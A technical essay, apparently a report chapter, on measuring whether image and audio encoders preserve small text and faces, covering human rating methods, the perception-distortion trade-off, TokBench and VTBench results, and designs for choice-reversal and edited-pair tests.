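Viewing distance determines whether small print can affect anyone's answer. Zhu and colleagues seated participants three screen heights from a television, where one pixel of a 1080-line picture spans about one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree). A character five pixels high then spans about five minutes, the size of the smallest letters a person with normal eyesight can read on an eye chart. From twice as far away, few people could read the ticket conditions even on the original poster, so an encoder that destroyed them would still pass the test.

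Resizing has a similar effect. *VLIC* (2025), another compression study, resized images to 480 pixels wide so that displays of different sizes would show them consistently. The same step would shrink five-pixel characters on a 1024-pixel poster to little more than two pixels. JPEG AIC studies often crop a region of 620 × 800 pixels from a large picture instead, which preserves detail, but the crop has to include the part that matters.

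Under a time limit, raters are more likely to miss small defects than large ones. They see a colour shift at once but have to search for a damaged word. In *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024), raters see flickering pictures for 8 seconds and then have 3 more seconds to answer. Such a short search is feasible because flicker draws attention to the areas that changed. Without flicker, raters could miss defects under the same limit, making an encoder look better than it is.

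The right viewing conditions depend on what researchers want to conclude. To test for a loss that may have affected an existing preference dataset, they should again use the original conditions. To rule out visible loss more generally, they should give raters zoom, unlimited time and in-place switching. If raters still can't tell the pictures apart, they almost certainly couldn't under ordinary conditions. However, people choosing between two posters may never notice a difference that zooming and switching reveal.

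Raters' skill and effort matter as much as the display. *GS-Codec* (2026) describes a listening test in which volunteers compared versions of a speech recording with a labelled original and scored each from 0 to 100. One was a hidden copy of the original, which should have scored 100 but averaged 78.6. One variant of the codec averaged 77.7, and both averages had a margin of error of about 5 points. The near tie is hard to interpret because listeners who mark an exact copy down by 21 points may also miss real damage.

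A rule for excluding unreliable raters may bias the result. In another codec test, *Switchcodec* (2026) excluded experienced listeners who scored the hidden original below 90 or scored any other sample above it. Listeners who can't hear a difference will sometimes score the codec higher by chance, so this rule removes people whose answers would support the claim that the codec is indistinguishable from the original. The remaining scores come from listeners who consistently rated the original at least as high as everything else, and may not represent the wider population.

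It is safer to screen raters on separate trials with an obvious answer. The in-place study included pairs with severe damage and pairs of identical images, and discarded 104 of 179 batches of crowdsourced answers because raters did poorly on these pairs. This removed more than half of the data, but the checks don't depend on whether a rater can see subtle damage.

An encoder and decoder can look better than they are if the test pictures have already passed through them. LILAC, an audio codec, is an extreme case because it is designed so that re-encoding its own output always gives exactly the same tokens. If its decoder adds no randomness, a second round of encoding and decoding leaves the sound unchanged, and nobody could tell the two versions apart. With natural speech as the source, however, LILAC averaged 51.4 points while the hidden original averaged 90.6. Re-encoding an image VAE's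 output isn't guaranteed to give the same latent, so the effect is probably smaller for image VAEs.

### Fidelity and realism

A two-alternative trial and an ABX trial can give opposite results for the same picture. Suppose a latent has lost the details of a small face, and the decoder replaces them with someone else's face, sharp and convincing. A rater who sees both versions side by side can see that they differ but can't tell which is the original, so accuracy stays near 50%. In an ABX trial, the same rater matches X to the right face almost every time.

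A test measures fidelity, or how closely a reconstruction resembles its source, if raters are told which picture is the original or can compare against it in another way, such as by matching a picture to it. If raters only judge which picture looks authentic, the test measures realism, even when the original is on the screen.

Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli proved in 2018 that fidelity and realism can conflict, a result known as the perception-distortion trade-off. Let X be an original and X̂ its reconstruction. Distortion is the average error between them under some chosen measure. The lack of realism is the statistical distance between the distribution of reconstructions and the distribution of originals. For a maximum distortion D, the best achievable value is

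P(D) = the smallest distance between the two distributions with average distortion no greater than D.

Lowering D leaves fewer reconstructions to choose from, so P(D) rises or stays the same. When the latent has lost information, the decoder with the lowest distortion will often produce pictures that don't look real.

Suppose a latent leaves it equally likely that a pixel was originally −1 (dark) or +1 (light). A decoder that minimises squared error outputs 0, a grey that never occurs in the originals, and its squared error is always 1. A decoder that randomly outputs −1 or +1 always produces a realistic value but is wrong half of the time. Each mistake has a squared error of 4, so the average is 2. Blau and Michaeli proved that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum mean squared error.

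When the images are faces, a decoder that minimises error averages all the faces compatible with the latent. The resulting blur fails tests of both realism and fidelity to the original. A decoder that outputs just one of those faces passes the realism test but fails the fidelity test. Both decoders use the same latent, so passing the realism test is almost no evidence of what the encoder kept. A good generator could pass it without using the latent at all.

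*Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) gives the example of a living room photograph reconstructed at 16 bits. The reconstruction was recognisable as the same kind of scene but differed from its source. Yet it scored 67.4 on the paper's raw quality scale, while the clean original scored 53.8.

Speech codecs can also change a speaker's voice without making the recording sound less natural. In *CodecMOS-Accent*, Huang, Sanders and Cooper (2026) tested nine speech codecs and 15 text-to-speech systems. Twenty-five listeners gave 19,600 sets of ratings on five-point scales. The original recordings averaged 4.05 for naturalness, and so did recordings encoded and decoded by one codec, NeuCodec. When listeners judged whether a sample and a reference recording came from the same speaker, the originals scored 4.76 and NeuCodec 4.12.

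Listeners had the reference recording available when rating naturalness as well as identity, so the comparison between the two is imperfect. The original recordings also contain some noise and other flaws, which limits how natural a faithful reconstruction can sound. A codec that removes noise can sound more natural than the original because it is less faithful. Two other codecs, NanoCodec and FACodec, scored slightly higher than the originals for naturalness, but the differences were well within the margins of error.

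### What image-compression studies have compared

Image compression research includes many human studies of reconstructions, but most compare two codecs with each other. Such comparisons go back at least to *Learning to Generate Images With Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Snell, Ridgeway and colleagues, 2015), which trained one autoencoder to minimise pixel error and another to preserve structural similarity. With the original in view, participants preferred the second autoencoder's reconstruction for 86.25% of 2,000 tiny greyscale images. The preferred reconstructions could still have been easy to tell from the originals.

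Recent studies have the same limitation. In *CADC* (2026), 25 participants saw each of 24 originals with reconstructions from three codecs and chose the reconstruction most consistent with the original. CADC's own codec won 58.5% of the 600 choices, compared with the third expected by chance. In the region-adaptive compression study, the researchers kept only comparisons in which their own method had the lowest bitrate, which left 13 of 24 pictures. This puts their method at a disadvantage because it used the fewest bits, but the remaining pictures may not be typical.

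*What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression* (Tatwawadi, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from Apple, collected 74,925 comparisons from 610 reviewers on an external platform. Reviewers compared two reconstructions with the original without knowing which codec had produced them. Apple's codec needed less than half the bitrate of established codecs such as AV1 and VVC to reach the same rating. Codecs that did best on pixel error needed two to three times the bitrate of those that people liked best. This is strong evidence against using pixel error to judge what people see. Wu and colleagues likewise report that conventional measures were inconsistent with human evaluation of reconstructed text and faces.

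These findings don't transfer directly to the latents of image generators, because codec developers can use more bits for difficult pictures, while a VAE gives all pictures of the same size equally large latents. Studies of tokenizers are more relevant, but they also tend to compare methods with each other. For example, *Diffusion Autoencoders are Scalable Image Tokenizers* (2025) describes collecting human preferences between its own tokenizer and alternatives.

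The JPEG committee's Assessment of Image Coding (AIC) project has developed tests for reconstructions that are nearly indistinguishable from their originals. AIC-2 tests only whether damage is visible. Its successor, AIC-3, also measures the size of the damage in fractions of a just-noticeable difference (JND). In AIC-3, raters see two compressed versions of a picture, each alternating with the original ten times a second, and choose the one that flickers more or answer "not sure".

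For one set of trials, the researchers enlarge each picture twofold and double every pixel's difference from the original, so that raters can see small differences. Raters also judge some of the pictures without these changes, using a button to switch between versions, which shows how visible the same damage is in ordinary viewing. The researchers then fit a statistical model to both sets of answers to place every picture on one scale.

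Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression*, applied this method to JPEG AI, a codec that uses neural networks to turn a picture into a latent and back. They compressed five pictures at ten bitrates each and collected 96,200 answers from 459 participants. The results were precise enough that, for a picture one JND from its original, the 95% confidence interval was less than 0.15 JND wide.

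Exaggerating the damage also made the raters more reliable. Checks flagged 51 of 98 batches of plain trials but only 46 of 600 batches of exaggerated trials. The checks tested whether raters were consistent and whether they identified the more heavily compressed version, so they probably removed both people who weren't trying and people who couldn't see the difference. This matters if researchers want to know what an average viewer notices.

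In the same study, most of the 15 automatic quality measures gave JPEG AI pictures better scores on average than pictures from older codecs with similar visible damage. An automatic measure calibrated on conventional compression may therefore miss damage from a neural decoder. The study's five pictures showed a face, water, a night scene, a landscape and buildings, so it provides little evidence about small print.

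The newer AIC2026 dataset is broader, with 70 originals and 9,618 versions compressed by conventional and learned codecs. The versions are spaced from about 0.2 to 4 JNDs according to an automatic measure. Human raters have not yet confirmed that spacing, and the paper presents the dataset as a basis for future human studies. Jenadeleh and colleagues found that 36 automatic measures disagreed substantially on small differences, especially for learned codecs. Some of these codecs can remove small structures or invent plausible details, the kinds of damage most likely to affect a poster's print.

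### When a visible difference matters

Raters may reliably spot a difference that nobody minds. Zhu and colleagues used a scale on which 5 means the damage is imperceptible and 4 means it is perceptible but not annoying. Videos in which a quarter of viewers could see a difference averaged 4.79, close to the 4.75 expected if those viewers answered 4 and everyone else answered 5. The damage therefore hardly bothered the viewers who could see it.

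Damage can be annoying without changing which of two outputs people prefer. If a decoder makes two concert posters slightly too yellow, people will still choose the one with legible ticket conditions. But smearing that one line of small print can change their choice, because it removes the only reason to prefer that poster, even though the poster looks almost the same.

A direct test would have raters choose between two originals, then between their reconstructions. The choice-reversal rate is the share of pairs in which the preferred picture changes. None of the compression and codec studies above measured this rate. They compared reconstructions with their source or with other reconstructions of the same source. The following design therefore applies known methods but is not an established procedure.

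People sometimes change their choice when they see the same pair of pictures again, so the test needs a control group that judges the originals twice. Researchers could have all raters judge the original pairs first. In a second session, a random half would judge the originals again, and the other half would judge the reconstructions. Leaving several days between sessions and changing the left-right order would make it harder for raters to repeat an answer from memory. The difference in how often the two groups reverse their choices estimates the effect of encoding and decoding.

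Suppose 80% of people prefer the legible poster, and each vote comes from a different randomly chosen person. Two votes on the original pair, which serve as the control, will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If the print is equally illegible in both reconstructions and people split evenly, a vote on the originals and a vote on the reconstructions will disagree 50% of the time. The encoder and decoder therefore account for 18 percentage points of this disagreement, but a study without the control would report all 50. When the same person votes twice, the control rate will usually be lower because personal tastes are fairly stable.

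More generally, let p be the share of people who prefer the left original and q the share who prefer its reconstruction. With independent voters, the increase in the reversal rate over the control is

(2p − 1)(p − q).

This formula shows that the reversal rate can fail to rise even when reconstruction changes people's preferences. If people are evenly split over the originals, p is 0.5 and the reversal rate does not increase, even if the decoder ruins one picture and 90% of people then prefer the other. If reconstruction strengthens an existing preference from 80% to 90%, the reversal rate falls from 32% to 26%. Researchers should therefore also report how much the vote shares change, and group the pairs by how strongly people preferred one original.

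Collecting several votes per pair makes reversals easier to interpret. With 15 independent votes on each version, the majority would almost always favour the legible original, and repeating the test on the originals would change the majority less than 1% of the time. If the reconstructions are equally illegible, the majority vote on them would differ from the vote on the originals half of the time.

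With single votes, about 113 second-session votes in each group give an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 32% to 50%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If only 5% of pairs depend on small print and the rest are unaffected, the overall increase shrinks to 0.9 percentage points. Detecting it would take about 42,500 votes per group, assuming a control rate of 32% for all pairs. Separately testing the pairs that differ in small print takes far fewer votes. Rescoring reconstructions with a reward model, a proxy for this test that takes less effort, can help find other pairs worth showing to people.

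The choice-reversal test also catches invented details better than a test of realism does. If the decoder gives both posters crisp but meaningless lettering, each may look authentic on its own, but people's choices between them will change. The test can't determine whether the encoder or the decoder caused the change.

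## Test sets built from small text and small faces

A choice-reversal study can need thousands of human votes, and researchers have to collect new ones for every encoder. For some details, recognition software can do part of the raters' work by reading a word or comparing a face before and after reconstruction to check whether the detail survived. TokBench (Wu et al.) does this for text and faces on a large scale.

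Wu and colleagues chose text and faces because they are often small, contain dense detail that compression easily destroys, and have errors that are obvious to people. *InsightTok* (Yue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites eye-tracking research in which faces and text attracted people's gaze whatever their task. Mature recognisers also exist for both, so scoring takes little compute. Once the reconstructions are ready, TokBench's image scores take about four minutes on one graphics card.

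### How TokBench selects words and faces

The text images come from eight public datasets, four of text in everyday scenes and four of documents such as receipts and infographics. Each word has a box marking its position and a transcription. Wu and colleagues measure how small the text is by its relative character size:

r = longer side of the word's box / (longer side of the image × number of characters).

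For example, if the word "refunds" is 42 pixels wide on a 1024-pixel poster, r is 42/(1024 × 7) = 0.0059. The formula treats all characters in a word as equally wide, which is accurate enough for sorting words by size.

They then remove words that couldn't give a fair result. They drop a word if its box is less than 5 pixels on the shorter side, if r is below 0.005, if the word contains characters the recogniser doesn't support, or if it is just one special symbol. They also drop every word that the recogniser misreads in the original image, because a misreading after reconstruction might then have nothing to do with the encoder or decoder. This leaves 6,000 images with 76,126 words.

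The faces come from WFLW, a dataset of photographs taken in natural settings, often of several people. After removing very elongated pictures, Wu and colleagues had 6,398 images with 9,739 annotated faces. A face detector found many more, and the researchers kept those with a confidence above 0.5 and a box longer than 5% of the image. The final set has 17,700 target faces.

### From reconstruction to score

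Each image is padded to a square and resized to 256, 512 or 1024 pixels. The model under test then encodes and decodes it. The output is returned to the image's original size, without the padding, and a text recogniser called PARSeq reads each word from a crop at its known position.

Word accuracy is the share of words that PARSeq reads exactly right, including upper and lower case. One wrong letter therefore counts as much as an unreadable smear. The normalised edit distance score is more forgiving. It uses D, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the recognised word sᵢ into the correct word ŝᵢ. With lengths lᵢ and l̂ᵢ and N words in total, the score is

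T-NED = 1 − (1/N) × Σ D(sᵢ, ŝᵢ) / max(lᵢ, l̂ᵢ).

The T-NED formula in the TokBench paper lacks the 1/N, but the published percentages make sense only as averages. If PARSeq reads "refunds" as "retunds" and gets the other two words right, word accuracy is 67%, while T-NED is 1 − (1/7)/3, or about 95%.

Both scores also penalise letters that are sharp but wrong. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) shows an example of such letters on a sign reconstructed by LlamaGen, a discrete tokenizer.

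For faces, a recognition network turns the original face and its reconstruction into two lists of numbers, called embeddings. The score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and usually near 0 for unrelated people. Both images use the same positions for facial landmarks such as the eyes, so the network doesn't have to locate them again in a damaged reconstruction.

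Resizing can destroy detail before the encoder receives the picture, so Wu and colleagues also score images that they padded, resized and restored without encoding. At 256 pixels, PARSeq reads 86.1% of small words in these images, so a model that scores 50% has lost about 36 points beyond the effect of resizing.

The resize-only baseline also partly corrects for a selection effect. The test set keeps only words that PARSeq read correctly in the original image, including some it got right by luck. If PARSeq reads borderline words correctly 80% of the time under tiny, invisible changes, its accuracy on them will fall from 100% to 80% even if the encoder preserves everything visible. Resizing also changes the pixels, so the resize-only score already includes some of that fall.

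### Effects of resolution and compression

At 256 pixels, Wu and colleagues count a word as small if its relative character size is between 0.02 and 0.03, or about 5 to 8 pixels. Accuracy on these words is 50.7% for the FLUX.1-dev VAE, 36.3% for the Stable Diffusion 3.5 VAE, and 6.9% for the SDXL VAE. UniTok, a discrete tokenizer with several codebooks, reaches 13.5%, while VQGAN, an influential older one with a single codebook, reaches 0.05%.

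"Small" means a relative size of 0.01 to 0.02 at 512 pixels and 0.005 to 0.01 at 1024 pixels. Words that count as small at 256 pixels count as medium at 512, and words that count as small at 512 count as medium at 1024, so we can compare the same words at two resolutions.

| Model | Latent and downsampling factor | Size 0.02–0.03, at 256 pixels | Same words at 512 pixels | Size 0.01–0.02, at 512 pixels | Same words at 1024 pixels |
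|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resize only | None | 86.1% | 98.2% | 92.5% | 98.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Continuous, 8 | 50.7% | 94.6% | 70.3% | 96.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Continuous, 8 | 36.3% | 91.6% | 56.6% | 95.8% |
| SDXL | Continuous, 8 | 6.9% | 62.9% | 16.5% | 75.8% |
| VA-VAE | Continuous, 16 | 6.9% | 58.7% | 12.7% | 69.5% |
| UniTok | Discrete, 16 | 13.5% | 51.9% | 17.3% | 47.9% |
| LlamaGen | Discrete, 8 | 4.4% | 56.7% | 12.1% | 71.6% |
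| LlamaGen | Discrete, 16 | 0.2% | 3.9% | 0.7% | 10.6% |
| VQGAN | Discrete, 16 | 0.05% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 2.7% |

Doubling the resolution gives each word four times as many latent cells. For SDXL, this raises accuracy on the same words from 6.9% to 62.9%. A team that shrinks 1024-pixel posters to 512 pixels before encoding them can therefore lose most of the small print that the VAE would have kept at full size. An encoder's score is meaningful only together with the resolution at which it was tested.

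The downsampling factor has a similar effect. At 256 pixels, overall accuracy rises from 4.3% with the factor-16 version of LlamaGen's tokenizer to 29.4% with the factor-8 version. For Open-MAGVIT2, another discrete tokenizer, it rises from 7.5% to 40.2%. Overall accuracy is the average of the small, medium and large classes, not weighted by the number of words in each. Channels and training matter too, which is why VA-VAE, with factor 16, slightly outperforms SDXL, with factor 8.

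The ticket conditions on the concert posters have characters about 5 pixels high at 1024 pixels, at the lower edge of the smallest class. In that class, accuracy is 95.2% after resizing alone, 83.7% for FLUX.1-dev, 74.9% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 31.4% for SDXL. Despite the large difference between Stable Diffusion 3.5 and SDXL, DiNa-LRM predicted preferences equally well with either as its backbone.

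Small faces show the same pattern. At 256 pixels, similarity is 0.85 after resizing, 0.52 for FLUX.1-dev, 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, 0.18 for SDXL and 0.05 for VQGAN. At 1024 pixels, Stable Diffusion 3.5 reaches 0.86 on small faces, while the best discrete tokenizer tested reaches 0.57.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether more text in the training data would help. They trained VQGAN models on ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs, with and without 230,000 additional text-rich images. Adding these images raised overall accuracy from 3.0% to 3.9% at factor 16 and from 26.0% to 27.5% at factor 8. They conclude that the tokenizer's design matters more than its training data. The experiment supports this for the usual training losses, which barely reward legible letters however much text the training data contains.

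### Video

For video, TokBench applies the same recognisers to each frame. With the shorter side resized to 256 pixels, PARSeq reads 76.1% of small words after resizing alone, 26.9% after reconstruction by Hunyuan-Video's VAE and 24.8% after reconstruction by CogVideoX's. Both VAEs compress about four frames into each time step and reduce height and width by a factor of 8. Step-Video's VAE compresses eight frames and reduces height and width by a factor of 16. PARSeq still reads 17.4% of its small words, compared with 0.5% for a continuous Cosmos VAE with the same compression. Overall face similarity drops less, from 0.90 after resizing alone to 0.77 for Hunyuan-Video. Wu and colleagues suspect that these VAEs saw many faces in training.

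Averaging over frames hides when errors occur. If a word is readable in half of the frames, it might be clear for the first half of the clip or flicker throughout. Viewers would probably mind the flicker more, but both cases score 50%. The 347,468 text instances also come from only 75 clips, whose frames overlap heavily in content, so error bars that treated the instances as independent would be far too narrow.

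### How standard measures can mislead

Developers usually report four general measures of reconstruction. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the mean squared error (MSE) between pixels. For pixel values from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE) decibels,

so halving the error adds about 3 decibels. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions. LPIPS passes both pictures through a pretrained vision network and measures the distance between their features, with weights that its developers fitted to human judgements of similarity between small patches. Higher PSNR and SSIM are better, and so is lower LPIPS.

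The fourth measure, rFID, compares the distribution of network features in a set of originals with the distribution in their reconstructions. A lower score is better. Because rFID doesn't compare each reconstruction with its own original, it measures realism more than fidelity.

At 256 pixels, UniTok preserves text better than VA-VAE, with an overall word accuracy of 44.6% against 37.0%, and it is almost twice as accurate on words in small text. But VA-VAE scores better on all the general measures, including PSNR (22.9 against 21.2 decibels) and LPIPS (0.16 against 0.20), so someone who used those measures to choose an encoder for posters would pick the wrong one.

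For portraits, though, the general measures would have been right, because VA-VAE's face similarity is 0.49 and UniTok's is 0.35. These measures average over the whole picture, and small text contributes little to the average. If a garbled line of print covers 0.5% of a poster, and its mean squared error is ten times that of the rest, PSNR falls by only about 0.2 decibels.

### Encoders released in 2026

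In *RoAR-VAE*, Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026) report TokBench scores for several newer encoders at 256 pixels. They measured PSNR separately, on ImageNet photographs. They also trained the same generator from scratch on each encoder's latents to test how easily it could learn from them, and averaged its scores on three benchmarks of how well pictures follow prompts.

| Encoder | Small words | All words | Small faces | PSNR | Generator score |
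|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoAR-VAE | 69.0% | 85.0% | 0.65 | 32.9 | 63.9 |
| FLUX.2 | 67.3% | 83.8% | 0.63 | 31.5 | 62.7 |
| FLUX.1 | 52.1% | 76.6% | 0.53 | 31.1 | 52.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 37.3% | 68.3% | 0.43 | 29.6 | 54.6 |
| VA-VAE | 7.1% | 37.2% | 0.22 | 26.3 | 61.7 |
| PAE | 3.3% | 29.0% | 0.19 | 25.9 | 61.1 |
| VTP | 0.1% | 6.9% | 0.10 | 25.8 | 60.1 |

PAE and VTP differ by only 0.15 decibels in PSNR, but PAE preserves more than four times as many words. PAE, VTP and VA-VAE were all designed to produce latents that a generator can learn easily, and their generator scores show that they do. An encoder that suits a generator can therefore be a very poor choice for a reward model that has to judge small text.

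RoAR-VAE suggests that this conflict is avoidable. During training, random noise damages the latent, and additional networks have to recover from it both the picture and a pretrained vision model's features. This pushes the encoder to store both coarse and fine information in a form that survives noise. That could also help reward models that read noisy latents, but nobody has tested this, and the TokBench scores come from clean latents.

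RoAR-VAE and FLUX.2 have latents of equal size (32 channels at factor 8), so their comparison is fair in that respect. FLUX.1 has half as many channels, which probably explains part of its 17-point deficit on small words. RoAR-VAE's 1.7-point lead over FLUX.2 is too small to mean much, since FLUX.1's score differs by 1.4 points between this table and the original TokBench results. Even the best encoder here is 17 points below the resize-only score of 86.1%.

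### Training on the details that the test measures

InsightTok is a discrete tokenizer whose developers added two losses, one for text and one for faces. To compute the text loss, they crop each detected word from the original and the reconstruction, pass both crops through a text-recognition network, and penalise differences between the network's internal features. The face loss works the same way, except that they first rotate and scale each face to a standard position. Because the crops exclude the background, errors in a small word are no longer averaged out over the whole picture.

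At 512 pixels, InsightTok's overall word accuracy is 53.1%, compared with 24.2% for IBQ, the best earlier tokenizer with the same compression. On small words, InsightTok scores 16.4% and IBQ 2.3%. Yue and colleagues also report drawbacks of the new losses.

| Training | All words | All faces | rFID | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual losses | 30.9% | 0.29 | 0.60 | 23.65 |
| Text and face losses, no weighting by area | 55.2% | 0.42 | 1.11 | 22.41 |
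| Text and face losses, weighted by area | 53.1% | 0.36 | 0.69 | 23.64 |

Without weighting, the new losses dominate training and damage the rest of the picture. Weighting each region by its share of the image area prevents almost all of this damage, and training takes only about 2% longer. But the smallest text then gets the smallest weight. A line of ticket conditions that covers 0.5% of the poster has a weight of 0.005.

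The results also qualify the conclusion that a tokenizer's design matters more than its training. In tests with a smaller model, Yue and colleagues varied how many of the detected regions, chosen at random, they included in the losses. Overall word accuracy was 23.5% with no regions included, 37.4% with half and 40.6% with all of them. The architecture was the same throughout, so changing the training losses can improve text a great deal.

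Comparing InsightTok with SDXL also shows that two encoders can preserve one kind of small detail about equally well but differ widely on another. InsightTok uses about 37 times fewer bits per pixel, assuming each SDXL latent number takes 32 bits, yet its word accuracy at 512 pixels is nearly as high (53.1% against 56.9%). Its face similarity is much lower (0.36 against 0.55).

A recogniser's scores become less reliable as evidence once developers train a tokenizer on its features, because the tokenizer might learn to preserve whatever the recogniser responds to, including patterns that people can't see. The text result mostly avoids this problem because InsightTok's loss uses a different recogniser from TokBench. For faces, the paper cites the same recognition method for both the loss and the score, so some of the gain may not carry over to human viewers.

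As a further check, Yue and colleagues trained one image generator on InsightTok's tokens and another, in the same way, on LlamaGen's. When they asked for long paragraphs on a blank background, the normalised edit distance score was 95.8% with InsightTok and 79.9% with LlamaGen. The generator could therefore use the detail that InsightTok added, as a reward model would also have to.

### How much depends on the recogniser

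Lin, Geng and colleagues (2025) created 100 posters for fictional films for *VTBench*, each with a large title and a smaller slogan, and 100 images of English research abstracts in small, dense type. They also translated the abstracts into Chinese, Hindi, Japanese and Korean and rendered 100 images in each language. Because TokBench's recogniser has a limited character set, these translations extend the test to other scripts.

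Gemma 3, a general model that handles pictures and text, reads both the original and the reconstruction. The main score is the character error rate, which is the edit distance between the two readings divided by the number of characters in the original's reading. It can exceed 100% if Gemma 3 produces a lot of extra text when reading the reconstruction. If it makes the same mistake on both, the mistake doesn't count as an error.

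Lin and colleagues repeated the poster test with two other recognisers. The table gives character error rates for six of the tokenizers and VAEs.

| Model | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5-VL | Nanonets-OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.45% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 5.2% | 0.04% | 0.13% |
| Infinity, larger version | 4.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| LlamaGen, factor 16 | 49% | 51% | 47% |
| MaskBiT, 16 bits | 73% | 77% | 104% |
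| MaskBiT, 18 bits | 79% | 76% | 73% |

All three recognisers agree on large differences, such as the one between FLUX.1-dev and LlamaGen, but they disagree on smaller ones. With Gemma 3, FLUX.1-dev seems far worse than Stable Diffusion 3.5, but with Qwen2.5-VL they are equal. The 18-bit version of MaskBiT has a higher error rate than the 16-bit version with one recogniser but a lower one with the other two. MaskBiT is therefore weak evidence that more capacity can come with worse text, which is what Lin and colleagues use it to show.

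The Chinese text shows how large a recogniser's own errors can be. With FLUX.1-dev, the images in the four non-Latin scripts have an average PSNR of 51.9 decibels, a typical pixel error of about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too small to see. Yet the character error rate for Chinese is 12.2%. Most of these errors probably arise because Gemma 3 reads the original and its nearly identical reconstruction differently, not because the VAE damaged the characters. A control that has Gemma 3 read the originals again after an invisible change would show how much of the error rate is this noise.

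A recogniser can also score damaged text too highly. PARSeq uses context within a word, so it may read "refunds" correctly even if one letter is badly damaged. People might also read the word correctly but still find the print ugly. Context helps much less with a price, a date or a booking code, where any character could come next, so a set of random strings would be a stricter test for these.

### What good scores leave out

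Text can stay readable while the rest of the picture changes. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o, as a reference system, to recreate each poster exactly. The character error rate was 1.8%, but the PSNR was 17.8 decibels, far below that of most encoders they tested. In TokBench, the factor-8 version of Open-MAGVIT2 had the highest overall word accuracy of any discrete tokenizer at 1024 pixels, although Wu and colleagues noticed clear colour distortion in its reconstructions. They acknowledge that their scores don't measure errors in contrast or saturation.

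Text and faces also can't be used to judge how well a latent representation preserves other small details. In the smaller InsightTok experiments, the text loss alone raised word accuracy from 23.5% to 41.4% but left face similarity at 0.27. The face loss alone raised face similarity to 0.37 but left word accuracy at 23.5%. Since the text loss didn't improve faces, we can't assume that it improves hands, jewellery or the texture of cloth.

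Wu and colleagues present their scores as closer to human judgement than the standard measures. Their evidence is a set of examples in which PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS give one reconstructed patch a better score but, they say, people would prefer the other. The paper describes no study with raters. The examples are convincing, but they show only that such disagreements occur, and they were chosen for that purpose. A proper test would show raters many randomly chosen pairs of reconstructions, each alongside its original, and count how often each measure's ranking matches the raters' choice.

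Even a text recogniser that matched human reading perfectly would measure legibility, not preference. Similarly, face similarity measures whether the face still belongs to the same person. For a generated portrait of nobody in particular, raters may not care if the identity changes slightly, as long as the eyes look natural.

TokBench's text set contains only words that were legible in the original, but to predict the choice between the two concert posters, a latent has to preserve the difference between real letters and meaningless strokes. It might preserve that difference even if PARSeq can no longer read the words, because neat lines of type can leave a different trace from random marks. Low word accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the difference is lost, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee that it is preserved, since the decoder might turn meaningless strokes into plausible letters.

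### Building a set for another detail

Pairs that differ only in the detail of interest avoid this problem because they directly test whether that difference survives encoding. The design below applies known methods to hands and isn't taken from a published study. Suppose researchers want to know whether an encoder preserves the difference between a normal hand and one with six fingers.

The researchers start with pictures of normal hands and use an editing model to add a finger. Most editing models slightly change the whole picture, so the researchers should paste only the edited region back into the original. They should also have the model redraw the hand in the five-fingered version. Otherwise, only the six-fingered hands would contain traces of editing, and a classifier could detect those traces instead of the extra finger. The editing model should use a different VAE from the one under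 test.

Next, raters compare the two versions at normal viewing size. If hardly anyone prefers the normal hand, either the extra finger is too small to notice or the edit failed, and the pair can't be used to test whether the representation has lost something that affects preferences. The researchers should keep pairs with moderate agreement as well as near-unanimous ones, as in any preference dataset.

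In TokBench, different size classes contain different words, so comparing them mixes the effect of size with those of font, background and word length. With edited pairs, researchers can instead place the same hand in the scene at several sizes, such as 20, 40 and 80 pixels, and find the size at which the difference between the paired images disappears.

It also helps to check that the set contains what it is supposed to contain. Lin and colleagues checked a separate VTBench set of 100 detailed pictures and found that edges covered 23.6% of the image area, compared with 11.1% in ImageNet photographs. Two other measures of fine detail were also higher. For matched pairs, these statistics should be nearly equal in both versions. If the six-fingered hands are consistently sharper, the test may measure sharpness rather than the number of fingers.

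The researchers then encode and decode both versions. A first check needs no recogniser. Let a and b be the two originals and â and b̂ their reconstructions. The ratio

‖â − b̂‖ / ‖a − b‖

compares the size of the pixel difference after reconstruction with its size before. A value near 0 means that the two hands have become almost identical. A value near 1 is less informative, because the decoder may have turned them into two different blurs.

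A classifier trained on other pictures can test whether the right difference survived by choosing the normal hand in each pair. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier should judge the originals, resized copies and reconstructions. Suppose there are 200 pairs, and it is right on 196 pairs of originals, 190 resized pairs and 130 pairs of reconstructions. Resizing then lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points, and encoding and decoding lower it by another 30.

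Some of those 30 points may come from the classifier, which might fail on reconstructed pictures because it never saw any in training. Raters can check this by judging the 70 pairs of reconstructions that it got wrong, mixed with some that it got right. If they still choose the normal hand in most of the 70, the reconstructions kept the difference and the classifier needs retraining on reconstructions.

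## Tracing a loss to the encoder, the decoder or the predictor

Suppose a team has made 200 pairs of concert posters that differ only in whether the ticket conditions are legible. When raters see the originals, they pick the legible poster in 95% of the pairs. When they see reconstructions, they pick it in only about half, and a reward model that receives the latents does no better. The encoder may have dropped the difference, or the decoder may have failed to render it and the reward model failed to use it. To find out which, the team can change one component at a time and keep the others fixed.

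### Before and after resizing and quantisation

Resizing is the easiest step to check. If the team only resizes the images and raters can't tell which poster is legible, the difference was lost before it reached the encoder.

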